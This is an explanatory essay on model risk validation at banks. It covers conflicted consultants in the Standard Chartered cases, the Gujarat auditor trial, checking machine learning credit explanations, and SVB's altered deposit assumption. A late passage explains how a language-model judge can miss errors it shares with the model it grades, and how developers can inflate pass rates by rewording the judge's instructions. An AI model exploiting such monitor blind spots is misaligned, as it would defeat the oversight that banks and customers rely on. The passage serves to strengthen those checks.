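A bank that can't validate all its models with its own staff can hire a consultancy or an accountancy firm to do some of the work. Banks often do this to save money. Suppose a specialist in fraud-detection models would cost a bank £120,000 a year as an employee, or £1,500 a day as a consultant. The consultant is cheaper if the bank needs fewer than 80 days of work a year, as most small banks probably do. Banks also buy validation when their own staff lack a particular skill, or when several new models have to be ready for the same launch date.

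In ProSight's 2026 survey, 69 per cent of respondents named cost as a barrier to expanding their validation capabilities, and 55 per cent named talent. The survey also found that 88 per cent of institutions outsource some part of the model lifecycle, though not necessarily validation.

### How an engagement runs

Suppose the bank in the small-business lending example hires a consultancy to validate the model whose developers left out refinanced loans. The two sides first agree on the scope. In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve told banks to set out the activities in a "clearly written and agreed-upon scope of work" and to make sure the work followed the guidance. If the scope covers the statistical method but takes the data as given, the consultants can do a careful job and never notice the missing loans. The model owner should therefore not write the scope.

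The consultants need the code, the documentation and the raw data. If the bank gives them only the data file the developers used, they can replicate the model perfectly and still miss errors in how that file was prepared. They also need to talk to the developers, who may be busy or unhelpful. If the fee is fixed, each week the consultants spend waiting for data reduces their profit, so they have a reason to accept whatever arrives first.

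The consultants send the bank a draft of their findings, and the bank's staff comment on it. These comments can correct outsiders' misunderstandings. For example, the developers might show that the refinanced loans are in a separate file the consultants never received. But the developers may also ask the consultants to call a serious flaw an "area for enhancement", and an examiner who sees only the final report can't tell which kind of comment changed it. The bank can address this by keeping the first draft and every comment.

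A bank can hire a consultancy for its competence, but the bank's own staff need the influence to get the findings acted on, because the consultants usually leave after the final report. They can't refuse a later exception or object to an extension, so somebody inside the bank has to log their findings, rate them and press the owner for repairs. That person must understand the report well enough to argue with the developers.

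In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC ask less of banks that use outside help than earlier guidance did. They describe sound practice as overseeing the work properly and integrating it into the bank's own model risk management, and say banks benefit from defining who is responsible for what. The guidance no longer mentions a written scope.

### Who chooses, pays and rehires the reviewer

A consultancy is in some respects more independent than the bank's own validators. It has no stake in the lending model's launch, and the head of small-business lending can't influence its staff's promotions. But the bank chooses the consultancy, pays it and decides whether to hire it again.

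In a hypothetical example, a consultancy makes a profit of £15,000 on a validation and expects another £100,000 from the bank's future work if it keeps the client. If reporting a flaw frankly would lower its chance of keeping the client from 90 to 70 per cent, the frank report costs it £20,000 in expected profit, which is more than it earns from the validation. If the firm plays down the flaw, there is a 2 per cent chance that the flaw comes to light and the firm loses £500,000 as other clients leave, an expected cost of £10,000. The firm therefore expects to make £10,000 more by playing down the flaw.

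A consultancy can also have a reason to be too harsh. If it sells model development as well as validation, it may hope that the bank will hire it to fix the defects it finds. Both problems are smaller if the person who hires the reviewer has no interest in the model's approval and the firm can't bid for the repair work.

An audit firm has a further conflict if it validates models for a bank whose accounts it audits. Those accounts include an estimate of future loan losses, which usually comes from a model. If the firm had validated that model, its auditors would have to judge their colleagues' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the services that American auditors can sell to the listed companies they audit, and bars valuations and outsourced internal audit, among others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted detailed rules in 2003.

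*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that Congress did not adopt a stronger proposal to make auditor rotation mandatory, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it. The act restricts a bank's own auditor, so a consultancy that does not audit the bank can sell it a review and large amounts of other work at the same time.

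### The New York cases

The best-documented cases of banks changing consultants' drafts come from compliance reviews, not model validations. Regulators had found or suspected breaches of money-laundering controls or sanctions, and the banks hired consultants to examine the controls or past payments. The consultants' reports went to regulators, whereas a validation report normally stays in the bank. In both cases, though, the bank under review chooses the reviewer, pays its fees and comments on its drafts.

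In 2004 the British bank Standard Chartered agreed with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the state's banking regulator to hire an independent consultant to review money-laundering controls at its New York branch. The bank chose Deloitte Financial Advisory Services. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which later became the state's banking regulator, found that Deloitte had removed a recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The recommendation concerned ways banks could manipulate payment messages to evade the controls. The DFS also found that a senior Deloitte employee had emailed the bank two confidential reports on other clients, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*.

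Deloitte had called the charges "unsupported by the facts" in 2012, according to PYMNTS's *Deloitte Faces $10 Million Fine, One-Year Ban*. It settled in June 2013, paying $10 million and taking no new consulting work at DFS-regulated banks for a year. Deloitte stressed in its statement that the investigation had found no evidence that the firm knew of, helped with or concealed any violation of law by the bank. That is a fair defence against a charge of helping to evade sanctions, but it does not address the charge that Deloitte dropped a recommendation because its client disliked it.

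The settlement also set out a code of conduct that the DFS intended to apply to other consultants. The consultant and the bank must disclose their previous three years of work together, and the final report must name every bank employee who commented substantively on the drafts. Both must keep a record of recommendations the bank did not adopt, and the consultant must report material disagreements to the DFS. The DFS can talk to the consultant without the bank present.

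The case against Promontory Financial Group was larger and more bitterly contested. Zagaris (2016), a lawyer, reports that Standard Chartered's lawyers hired the firm in April 2010 to review old payments involving countries and people under US sanctions. Promontory earned $54.5 million from the project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014. The DFS relied partly on Promontory's findings when it fined the bank $340 million in 2012.

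In August 2015 the DFS accused Promontory of a "lack of independent judgment". It said the firm had changed its reports to "soften" and "tone down" the language, sometimes at the request of the bank or its lawyers and sometimes on its own initiative. The heading "New Potential Violations" became "Highlights of Changes". Promontory also left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.

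Promontory replied that the DFS had misread "a handful of emails taken out of context" and had found "no substantive errors" in two years of investigation. The firm had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion. Its lawyer argued that the DFS had a conflict of interest, because its former head, Benjamin Lawsky, had left to start a consultancy that might benefit from the case. Promontory's defence and the DFS's accusation could both be true, since a report can count every payment correctly and still make the results sound harmless.

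The DFS first cut off Promontory's access to confidential supervisory information, which the firm needed for most such work in New York. They settled two weeks later, so no court tested the allegations. Promontory paid $15 million and agreed to take on no new work of that kind for six months. It accepted that some of its actions did not meet the DFS's current requirements, but admitted no wrongdoing. It also promised to document any change a client suggested to a report for the DFS.

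The payment was about 28 per cent of Promontory's revenue from the project, so it may have been less than the firm's profit, though the firm also faced lost business and damage to its reputation. Regulators found the firm hard to replace. According to Freifeld's *Promontory did work for Standard Chartered in new U.S. probe*, a source told Reuters that federal and state authorities let Promontory continue a separate review of the bank after the DFS subpoenaed the firm, because changing consultants would be too disruptive.

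In a third case, from 2014, PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension over its work for the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi. According to Zagaris, PwC discovered that the bank had told staff to strip payment messages of details that would have triggered sanctions alerts. PwC drafted a warning that it would have investigated differently had it known. At the bank's request, it removed the warning and wrote that the instructions did not affect the completeness of the data.

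These cases show that clients can get well-known firms to change their drafts, but not how often this happens, because the DFS investigated only a few engagements and the others remain confidential.

### A trial of independent auditors in Gujarat

A better test would compare reviewers who are paid in different ways. Duflo and colleagues ran one with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where large polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year to measure pollution in its air and water emissions.

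The existing safeguards barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and the average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The new system differed in four ways:

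| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Fee | The plant negotiated and paid it | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges re-measured 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the re-checks |

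Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, while the re-checks found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

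The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, from 29 to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

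Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely closed plants that exceeded them only slightly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

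The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, because reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. But the bonus began at the same time for all the plants in the new system, so something else may have caused the jump. The researchers thought that higher fees alone would have changed little, because unsupervised auditors could simply keep the money.

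### What would carry over to banks

The result most relevant to banks is that the same firms reported more honestly when the terms of their work changed. A consultancy's good name gives a bank little protection if the model owner chooses, pays and rehires the firm. The old Gujarat system also suggests that rotating firms every three years is not enough, because each new firm still depends on the client for its next job.

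A bank could copy much of the new system internally. It could approve four or five firms, draw one at random for each validation, pay a fixed fee from a central budget, and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the reviews without notice. If the bank buys 20 validations a year at £50,000 each, repeating four would add £200,000 to a bill of £1 million. The fee must cover the time a proper review takes, since a bank that always picks the cheapest bid may pay for an incomplete review.

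These changes would protect the consultants from the model owner, but the bank as a whole would still pay them. That conflict of interest matters less for a lending model than it did for the plants in Gujarat, because a bank loses money when it misjudges borrowers, whereas a plant gains nothing from an accurate pollution reading. It matters more for a model that sets the bank's capital requirement, because a flaw that lowers the requirement can benefit the whole bank. To remove the conflict, a supervisor or another outside body would have to assign and pay the validators. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

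The re-checks would be harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings, but two competent validators can disagree about whether an assumption is reasonable. If the bank paid validators for matching the second reviewer, they would have a reason to report the flaws everyone looks for and leave out unusual ones. It would be safer to re-check facts, such as whether the first firm ran the tests it described, whether its results replicate, and whether the findings in its working notes reached the report.

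Random assignment also gives auditors unfamiliar clients, which was a small problem in Gujarat. An engineer can measure an unfamiliar plant's waste water in a day, while a consultant may need weeks to learn how a bank's models fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. A bank could assign each firm a group of related models for two or three years and re-check its work every year.

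Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because accurate reports exposed them to penalties. More than 70 per cent of readings over ten times the limit led to closure warnings or disconnected utilities. American banks face no such penalties merely for departing from SR 26-2, so more honest validation reports might change their behaviour less.

### When the bank buys the model itself

A bank that buys a model from a vendor still has to validate it, and under SR 26-2 either its own staff or an outside party can do so. The vendor may refuse to hand over the code, data or method because they are trade secrets. In ProSight's survey, 2 per cent of respondents said that vendors explain the opaque parts of their models very or extremely well, compared with 1 and 3 per cent in the previous two years.

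Some vendors commission validations of their own products, but 48 per cent of respondents said that no more than a tenth of their vendors do this and provide the evidence. These validations are useful, but the vendor chooses and pays the validator, much as plants chose and paid their auditors under the old Gujarat system. They also can't show whether the model suits a particular bank's customers.

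The Federal Reserve and OCC recommend comparing a vendor model's output with actual outcomes, which a bank can do without seeing the code. The bank can learn from a large gap that the model is wrong for its customers, but not why.

Banks have little power to make vendors respond. When a vendor fails to meet requirements for documentation, validation or testing, 54 per cent of institutions record a validation finding and 14 per cent stop using the vendor, according to ProSight. Few seem to drop vendors in practice, since 96 per cent had ended no such relationship in the past three years. Many banks can't afford to build a replacement, and vendors presumably know this. A bank has more power before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another vendor, so that is the time to demand documentation, test access and notice of changes to the model. ProSight found that many contracts lack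 specific terms on these points.

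## Machine learning models and the limits of validators' competence

A bank can own a model, including all its code and data, and still struggle to explain why the model rejected a particular customer. This often happens with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the data instead of fitting a formula that a developer chose beforehand. SR 26-2 still covers machine learning credit models, so a bank that follows it needs validators who can challenge them.

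### What validators lose when a bank gives up regression

The traditional credit model is a logistic regression. The developer chooses perhaps a dozen inputs, and the program estimates a coefficient, or weight, for each. Suppose the coefficient on the debt ratio, the share of an applicant's income that goes on debt payments, is 0.03 per percentage point. If the ratio rises by 10 points, the odds of default rise by 35 per cent, because e^0.3 is about 1.35. A validator can ask whether 35 per cent is plausible and whether data from other years give a similar figure. If the coefficient is negative, a higher debt ratio lowers the predicted odds of default, and the validator knows that something is probably wrong.

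A common machine learning alternative adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio is above 40 per cent, and slightly raises or lowers each group's estimated risk. A model with 500 trees of 16 groups each contains 8,000 of these adjustments, and a validator can learn little from any one of them.

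The developer of a machine learning model that predicts default doesn't have to state in advance how debt affects default, so the validator has no theory to test. The validator can partly make up for this by plotting how the estimated risk changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. But the plots usually show averages, which can hide an input that raises the estimated risk for one group and lowers it for another. Developers can also constrain the model so that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's estimated risk.

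Having many inputs also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose the developers include the number of calls a customer received from the bank's collections department. Most of those calls came after the customer stopped paying, so the input predicts default very well in old data but is useless for new applicants. A validator would probably spot this error among 12 inputs but could easily miss it among 300.

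The developer makes many decisions while tuning the model, which means searching for the settings that work best, such as the number of trees and the maximum number of questions in each. Trying five values for each of four settings produces 625 versions of the model. Suppose all 625 are equally good, but luck in the test data typically moves each version's measured accuracy by half a percentage point. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. In practice, the versions share the same test data, so the overstatement is smaller. The validator can avoid the problem by testing the chosen version on data the developer has never seen.

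Every credit model becomes less accurate as customers and the economy change. Machine learning models may deteriorate faster because they can pick up patterns that lasted only a year or two, and a bank may refit them often to keep up. If it refits a model every month and validates it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions are used without a full validation. Sharma (2026) argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the usual validation methods may become less effective when a model changes between reviews, and that banks should add more continuous monitoring. Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, also noted that the 2011 guidance gave little indication of how explainable a complex model had to be.

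Validators can still compare a machine learning model's forecasts with actual outcomes and with the forecasts of a simple regression. If the regression does almost as well, they can reasonably ask why the bank needs a model that is harder to check. Regressions can also be harder to interpret than they look, because the coefficients on two closely related inputs, such as income and house value, may mislead even if the forecasts are accurate. The loss of competence matters most for models whose outcomes take years to arrive, because until then validators can only judge the reasoning behind the model.

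### Checking the reasons given to refused applicants

US fair lending rules require banks to tell declined applicants why they were turned down. *From gatekeeper to coach* reports that a model risk manager at a large bank raised the problem of meeting this requirement after the bank moved its credit decisions to opaque machine learning models.

Suppose a bank refuses a personal loan if a model estimates the chance of default at 10 per cent or more. One applicant missed a payment last year, uses 90 per cent of their card limit and has a short credit history. The model estimates a 20 per cent chance of default for this applicant and 4 per cent for an otherwise identical applicant without these three features.

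The trees add 12 points if an applicant has missed a payment, has high card use, or both, and 4 points for a short history. The validator can't read these rules from 500 trees, but can change the applicant's details and rerun the model.

| Change to the applicant's details | Estimated chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 20% | Refuse |
| Low card use | 20% | Refuse |
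| Long credit history | 16% | Refuse |
| No missed payment and low card use | 8% | Approve |

The simplest way to explain the decision is to change one input at a time and see how far the estimate falls. This method gives the short credit history as the only reason, because neither of the other changes makes any difference on its own.

Many analysts instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The method starts with the comparison applicant, adds the three features in each of the six possible orders, and averages each feature's effect across those orders. The missed payment adds 12 points in the three orders where it comes before high card use and nothing in the other three, so its average is 6. High card use also averages 6, and the short history averages 4. The three averages add up to 16 points, the gap between 4 and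 20 per cent.

The two methods put different reasons at the top of the letter, although both calculations are correct. The first shows which single change would lower the estimate most, while the second divides the whole gap among the features. An applicant who believed the first letter could wait years for a longer credit history and still be refused at 16 per cent. The Shapley values are more helpful, as long as the letter makes clear that the applicant has to fix both the missed payment and the card use.

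Shapley values can also differ if the developers change the comparison applicant. If the new comparison applicant also has high card use, their estimate is 16 per cent, and the missed payment adds nothing to it. The method then gives the short credit history as the only reason. A validator should therefore ask who chose the comparison applicant and why. InvestmentNews' *Explaining the unexplainable*, an opinion article, warns that tools can interpret the same decision differently and that no universal benchmark exists for judging explanations.

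To test the letters, the validator can take 500 refused applicants, change the inputs that each letter names to those of a typical approved applicant, and run the model again. The validator then does the same with an equal number of inputs that the letter doesn't mention. If the stated reasons are right, the first set of changes should lower the estimates much more. The altered applicants have to be realistic, because the training data contains no 19-year-olds with 30-year credit histories and the model's estimate for one means very little.

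The validator also has to check how the bank turns inputs into written explanations. If 30 inputs describe card use and each adds 0.3 points, card use adds 9 points in total. But if the bank ranks the inputs separately, a missed payment that adds 3 points would still come first.

The validator should test the explanation tool on a small artificial model whose rules are known, such as the one with three features above, to see whether the tool recovers those rules. The validator can also refit the real model on a different random sample of past customers. If the two models are equally accurate but the same applicants get different reasons, the bank should be cautious about relying on either explanation.

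Even a perfect explanation shows only what the model uses. In the small-business example, a tool could correctly show that high card use raised an applicant's score without revealing that the developers had left out the refinanced loans. An explanation tool helps a validator who already suspects a problem, but it can't replace checks on the data.

### How many validators work on AI

In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 75 per cent of banks assigned less than 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI models. At a bank with 60 validators, that is fewer than three people.

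According to Deloitte's text, 76 per cent of small banks and 81 per cent of medium-sized ones assigned less than 10 per cent of their validation staff to AI models, but its chart gives the same figures for less than 5 per cent. The chart is probably right, because averaging its figures with the 65 per cent of large banks below 5 per cent gives about 74 per cent, close to the overall figure of 75 per cent.

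A small share of staff is no problem for a bank with no AI models, and only 67 per cent of the banks said they used AI or machine learning. But even if every bank without AI was among those that gave it less than 5 per cent of their validators, the rest of that group would be 42 per cent of all the banks. So at least 63 per cent of the banks that use AI gave it less than 5 per cent of their validators.

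Only 29 per cent of the banks with AI models considered their model risk framework fully adequate for governing those models, although most of the others thought it adequate to some extent. About 60 per cent had added special processes for AI, compared with 40 per cent in 2023. When Deloitte asked about the main challenge in validating AI, the largest group, 36 per cent, chose the models' complexity and the difficulty of interpreting them.

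Explainability was also the most common obstacle to validating AI in ProSight's 2026 survey, named by 67 per cent of respondents. Neither survey tested whether validators could do the work. A bank might have a few excellent specialists who can validate its AI models, or ten people who rerun the developers' tests.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked financial firms in the United Kingdom how they understood their AI systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all the AI systems but 53 per cent of those that firms rated highly important,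 so firms often understand their most important systems least well.

The two authorities published the survey in October 2026. It had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered in full, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Those findings describe the 105 firms, not the whole sector. The respondents included financial firms other than banks. Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that in the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partially understood their AI and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The questions were different, so the two surveys can't show whether understanding has improved.

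### Who reviews generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so a validator at an American bank can't cite it as grounds for reviewing a chatbot. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net commentary, most banks had already put Microsoft's Copilot assistant into use without validation by classifying it and similar applications as productivity tools. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such systems by default while the earlier guidance was in force.

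ProSight's figures suggest that the label a bank gives an AI system affects whether anyone validates it.

| How the bank classifies the AI system | Banks that validate at least sometimes | Banks that never validate |
|---|---|---|
| As a model | 87% | 13% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 58% | 42% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 40% | 60% |

The systems in the three groups probably differ, and some tools may be too trivial to validate. But a business unit that wants to launch quickly has a reason to argue for the label that brings the least scrutiny. Even before SR 26-2 appeared, 59 per cent of ProSight's respondents said their institutions listed AI systems separately, up from 14 per cent in 2025. The guidance is likely to make separate listing more common.

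The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model on which others build applications. This is reasonable for the whole model, since nobody can test every task someone might give it, but a bank can validate one use. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan files, and a validator compares 300 summaries with the files and finds no serious errors. When no errors are found, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1 per cent. At 1,000 summaries a day, that still allows up to 10 serious errors daily, and the bank can decide whether that is acceptable. If the supplier changes the model, the validator has to repeat the test.

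In a March 2026 paper that the Risk.net commentary describes, Sharma proposed treating both the generative system and the applications built on it as models and validating them before use. He accepted that these validations couldn't be as thorough as those of traditional models. He based the proposal partly on tests whose results he did not publish for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't check how well his approach worked.

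Committees now do some of the work validators would otherwise do. In ProSight's survey, 28 per cent of respondents said that a separate AI committee or working group was responsible for AI policy, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. *Model Risk*, which summarises Risk.net's benchmarking study, reports that most banks have AI governance committees but that responsibility is fragmented, and that model risk teams have more AI work without more resources. A committee of lawyers, technology managers and business heads may have the authority to stop a system, but it needs someone who can test the system and advise when to stop it. In October 2026, the FCA said that some firms lacked formal processes for testing, challenging and approving AI uses, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

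Banks rely mostly on staff to catch errors once a system is in use. Human review was the most common control in ProSight's survey, at 71 per cent, while only 10 per cent measured how often a system made things up. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in Risk.net's study use tools to monitor whether human review works. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered do so, so the largest banks seem to be ahead. A bank can test its reviewers fairly cheaply by slipping a few wrong summaries into each employee's queue and counting how many the employee approves.

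The bank also needs records of what staff approved. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* found only one bank that records and reviews all prompts and outputs of its generative models in use. About half of the banks keep logs mainly for audits or for investigating incidents. Without logs, a validator who joins after the launch can't tell whether staff caught errors or the system made none.

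The OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve have nonetheless asked banks how they limit, monitor and audit AI agents and how they would shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The OCC's framework for examiners also covers testing and independent challenge, so validators may regain some support from supervisors.

### Testing language models with other language models

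Automation is already common in ordinary validation but hasn't clearly improved it. In Deloitte's survey, 44 per cent of banks had automated some statistical tests. On accuracy, 21 per cent reported a significant improvement from automation and 48 per cent reported none.

Generative AI gives banks a stronger reason to automate testing, because people can't read everything it produces. Almost a third of the banks in Risk.net's study have partly automated their tests of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. Some use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, but few use it to approve a system without human sign-off.

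Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 5 per cent, or 500, are wrong. Checking them all at three minutes each would take an employee 500 hours. An automated judge can mark them all within the day, and staff then need to read only the answers it flags. If it catches 80 per cent of the errors, it misses 100.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at catching every kind of error. But the two models probably learned from much of the same public text, and they may come from the same supplier. In the British survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin. If the bank also gives both models the same out-of-date list of fees, the judge will approve every answer that quotes an old fee.

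If 200 of the 500 errors come from mistakes that the judge shares, and it catches only 10 per cent of these but 80 per cent of the other 300, it catches 260 in total and misses 240 instead of 100. The bank might not notice. If it had measured the judge's success rate as 80 per cent on planted errors, it would estimate from the 260 caught that there were 325 errors in total and conclude that only 65 got through.

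A language model used to judge another may make the same mistakes, as two human reviewers who trained together might, but two models can be far more alike than two people. A judge from a different supplier should help, though its training text may still overlap with that of the model it judges. An ordinary program that checks whether every figure in an answer appears in the bank's current fee list is much cruder, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. AI companies that use their own models to review new ones face a similar problem.

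The bank can estimate how many errors the judge misses by having staff check a random sample of the answers it approved. Suppose the judge also wrongly flags 190 good answers, flagging 450 in total and approving 9,550. If staff check 400 of the approved answers and find 10 wrong, the bank can estimate that about 240 errors got through, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 115 to 435. Checking the flagged answers and the sample takes about 43 hours instead of 500. The staff who check them need to know the bank's products well, so the bank still needs competent people, but for fewer hours.

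A language model used to judge a chatbot's answers doesn't share a validator's incentives to protect a bonus or please a manager, but somebody has to write its instructions and choose the pass mark. If the chatbot's developers do so, they can raise its pass rate by changing a sentence in the instructions, which is easier than persuading a validator to withdraw a finding. The validators should therefore control the instructions, keep every version, and mark the same sample of answers again after each change.

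## Silicon Valley Bank: the interest-rate limits and the changed assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, measured its exposure to rising interest rates with an ordinary model that most validators could understand. For several years the results breached the bank's own limits. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption in the model, which brought the results back within the limits without reducing the risk.

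SVB was a California bank whose customers were mostly technology and life sciences companies and the funds that invested in them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they had raised. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its April 2023 review, SVB put much of this money into long-term mortgage bonds backed by government agencies. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

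Existing fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The Federal Reserve raised its rate from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent during 2022. According to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, SVB's unrealised losses on its bonds grew from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than its $15.5 billion of capital.

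On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March.

### Economic value of equity

SVB measured its interest-rate risk using net interest income and economic value of equity (EVE). Net interest income is the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year. EVE is the value today of the payments a bank expects from its assets, minus the value today of the payments it expects to make on its liabilities. To measure risk with EVE, the bank recalculates it at a higher interest rate and reports the percentage fall.

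Deposits are the hardest part of this calculation because customers can usually withdraw them at any time, so the bank has to assume how long they will stay. If customers leave low-interest deposits in place for years while interest rates are high, the bank can earn more on the money. The calculation therefore treats long-lasting deposits as a smaller liability when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

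Suppose a bank owns bonds worth $100 million and owes depositors $90 million, so its economic value of equity (EVE) is $10 million. As a rough rule, a payment due in five years loses 5 per cent of its present value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If the bonds pay out in five years and rates rise by two points, the bonds lose 10 per cent, or $10 million. The change in EVE also depends on when the bank assumes customers will withdraw their deposits.

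| Assumed time until withdrawal | Value of bonds | Value of deposits | EVE | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $90m | $88.2m | $1.8m | 82% |
| 3 years | $90m | $84.6m | $5.4m | 46% |
| 5 years | $90m | $81m | $9m | 10% |

If the bank's limit is a 20 per cent fall in EVE, it breaches the limit when it assumes customers will stay three years and complies when it assumes five, even though its bonds and customers are the same. If the customers actually leave after one year, it loses 82 per cent of its EVE whatever it assumed.

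SVB's outer limit for a two-point rise was also 20 per cent, according to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, which summarises a January 2025 court filing. If the bank breached a limit, its treasurer had to propose a way back into compliance. Members of two committees and the financial risk department, part of the second line, had to review and approve the plan.

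### How the assumption changed

SVB had breached its EVE limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. It was over them for most of the period between September 2020 and October 2022. The FDIC alleges that in 2021 members of the asset-liability committee, which managed interest-rate risk, discussed changing the deposit assumptions to lower the measured EVE sensitivity. SVB hired a consultancy, Curinos, to advise on those assumptions. In January 2022 the board's risk committee received a report that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling".

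The change took effect in April. According to the FDIC, SVB raised the time it assumed deposits would stay from 5.5 to 12 years. The Washington Post (2023) reported, from the bank's securities filings, that a two-percentage-point rise in rates would have cut the bank's measure by more than 27 per cent before the change and by less than 5 per cent after it.

Two former employees told the newspaper that the asset-liability committee had approved the change, and one said that the chief financial officer, Daniel Beck, had pushed for it. The FDIC similarly alleges that Beck insisted on the change and that nobody on the asset-liability or risk committee objected, although one of the former employees said that several mid-level officials were uncomfortable with it.

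The same newspaper reported that historical deposit data supported the change. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter on the bank and its parent company, describes the support as poor. That support consisted of a consultant's study and the bank's own analysis. The Federal Reserve objected that the deposits had grown too recently, that there was too little history, and that customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly.

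The Federal Reserve's objection is persuasive. SVB's deposits grew from $103 billion to $191 billion in 2021, so at least 46 per cent of the money had been at the bank for less than a year. The bank could not know from experience that this money would stay for 12 years. The historical data may have been accurate for its older customers but a poor guide to the new ones.

The Federal Reserve's account of the change mentions no independent validation. SVB did not compare its interest-rate forecasts with actual outcomes, and its asset-liability committee only occasionally saw how the results varied with the main assumptions. A validator could have shown the committee that compliance depended on one uncertain number by recalculating EVE with deposits staying for 4, 5.5, 8 and 12 years.

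The Federal Reserve concluded that the financial risk group acted "more in collaboration than as an effective challenge to the business". Internal audit had reported incorrect data and weak governance of the interest-rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed.

### What happened to the balance sheet

SVB increased its exposure to rising rates while it was lowering the measured risk. In March 2022 it began to end its interest-rate swaps, contracts that gain value when rates rise and so offset losses on bonds. In a text message quoted by the FDIC, the chief financial officer told the chair of the board that the bank was removing part of a $10 billion position, which would bring in about $55 million of gains and add nearly $19 million to net interest income that year. By July SVB had removed the remaining hedges that protected its income from rising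 rates. Its managers were more worried that a recession would push rates down.

Meanwhile, customers withdrew money or moved it into accounts that paid interest, so deposits became less stable while the model assumed they were becoming more stable. Within months SVB exceeded its EVE limits again.

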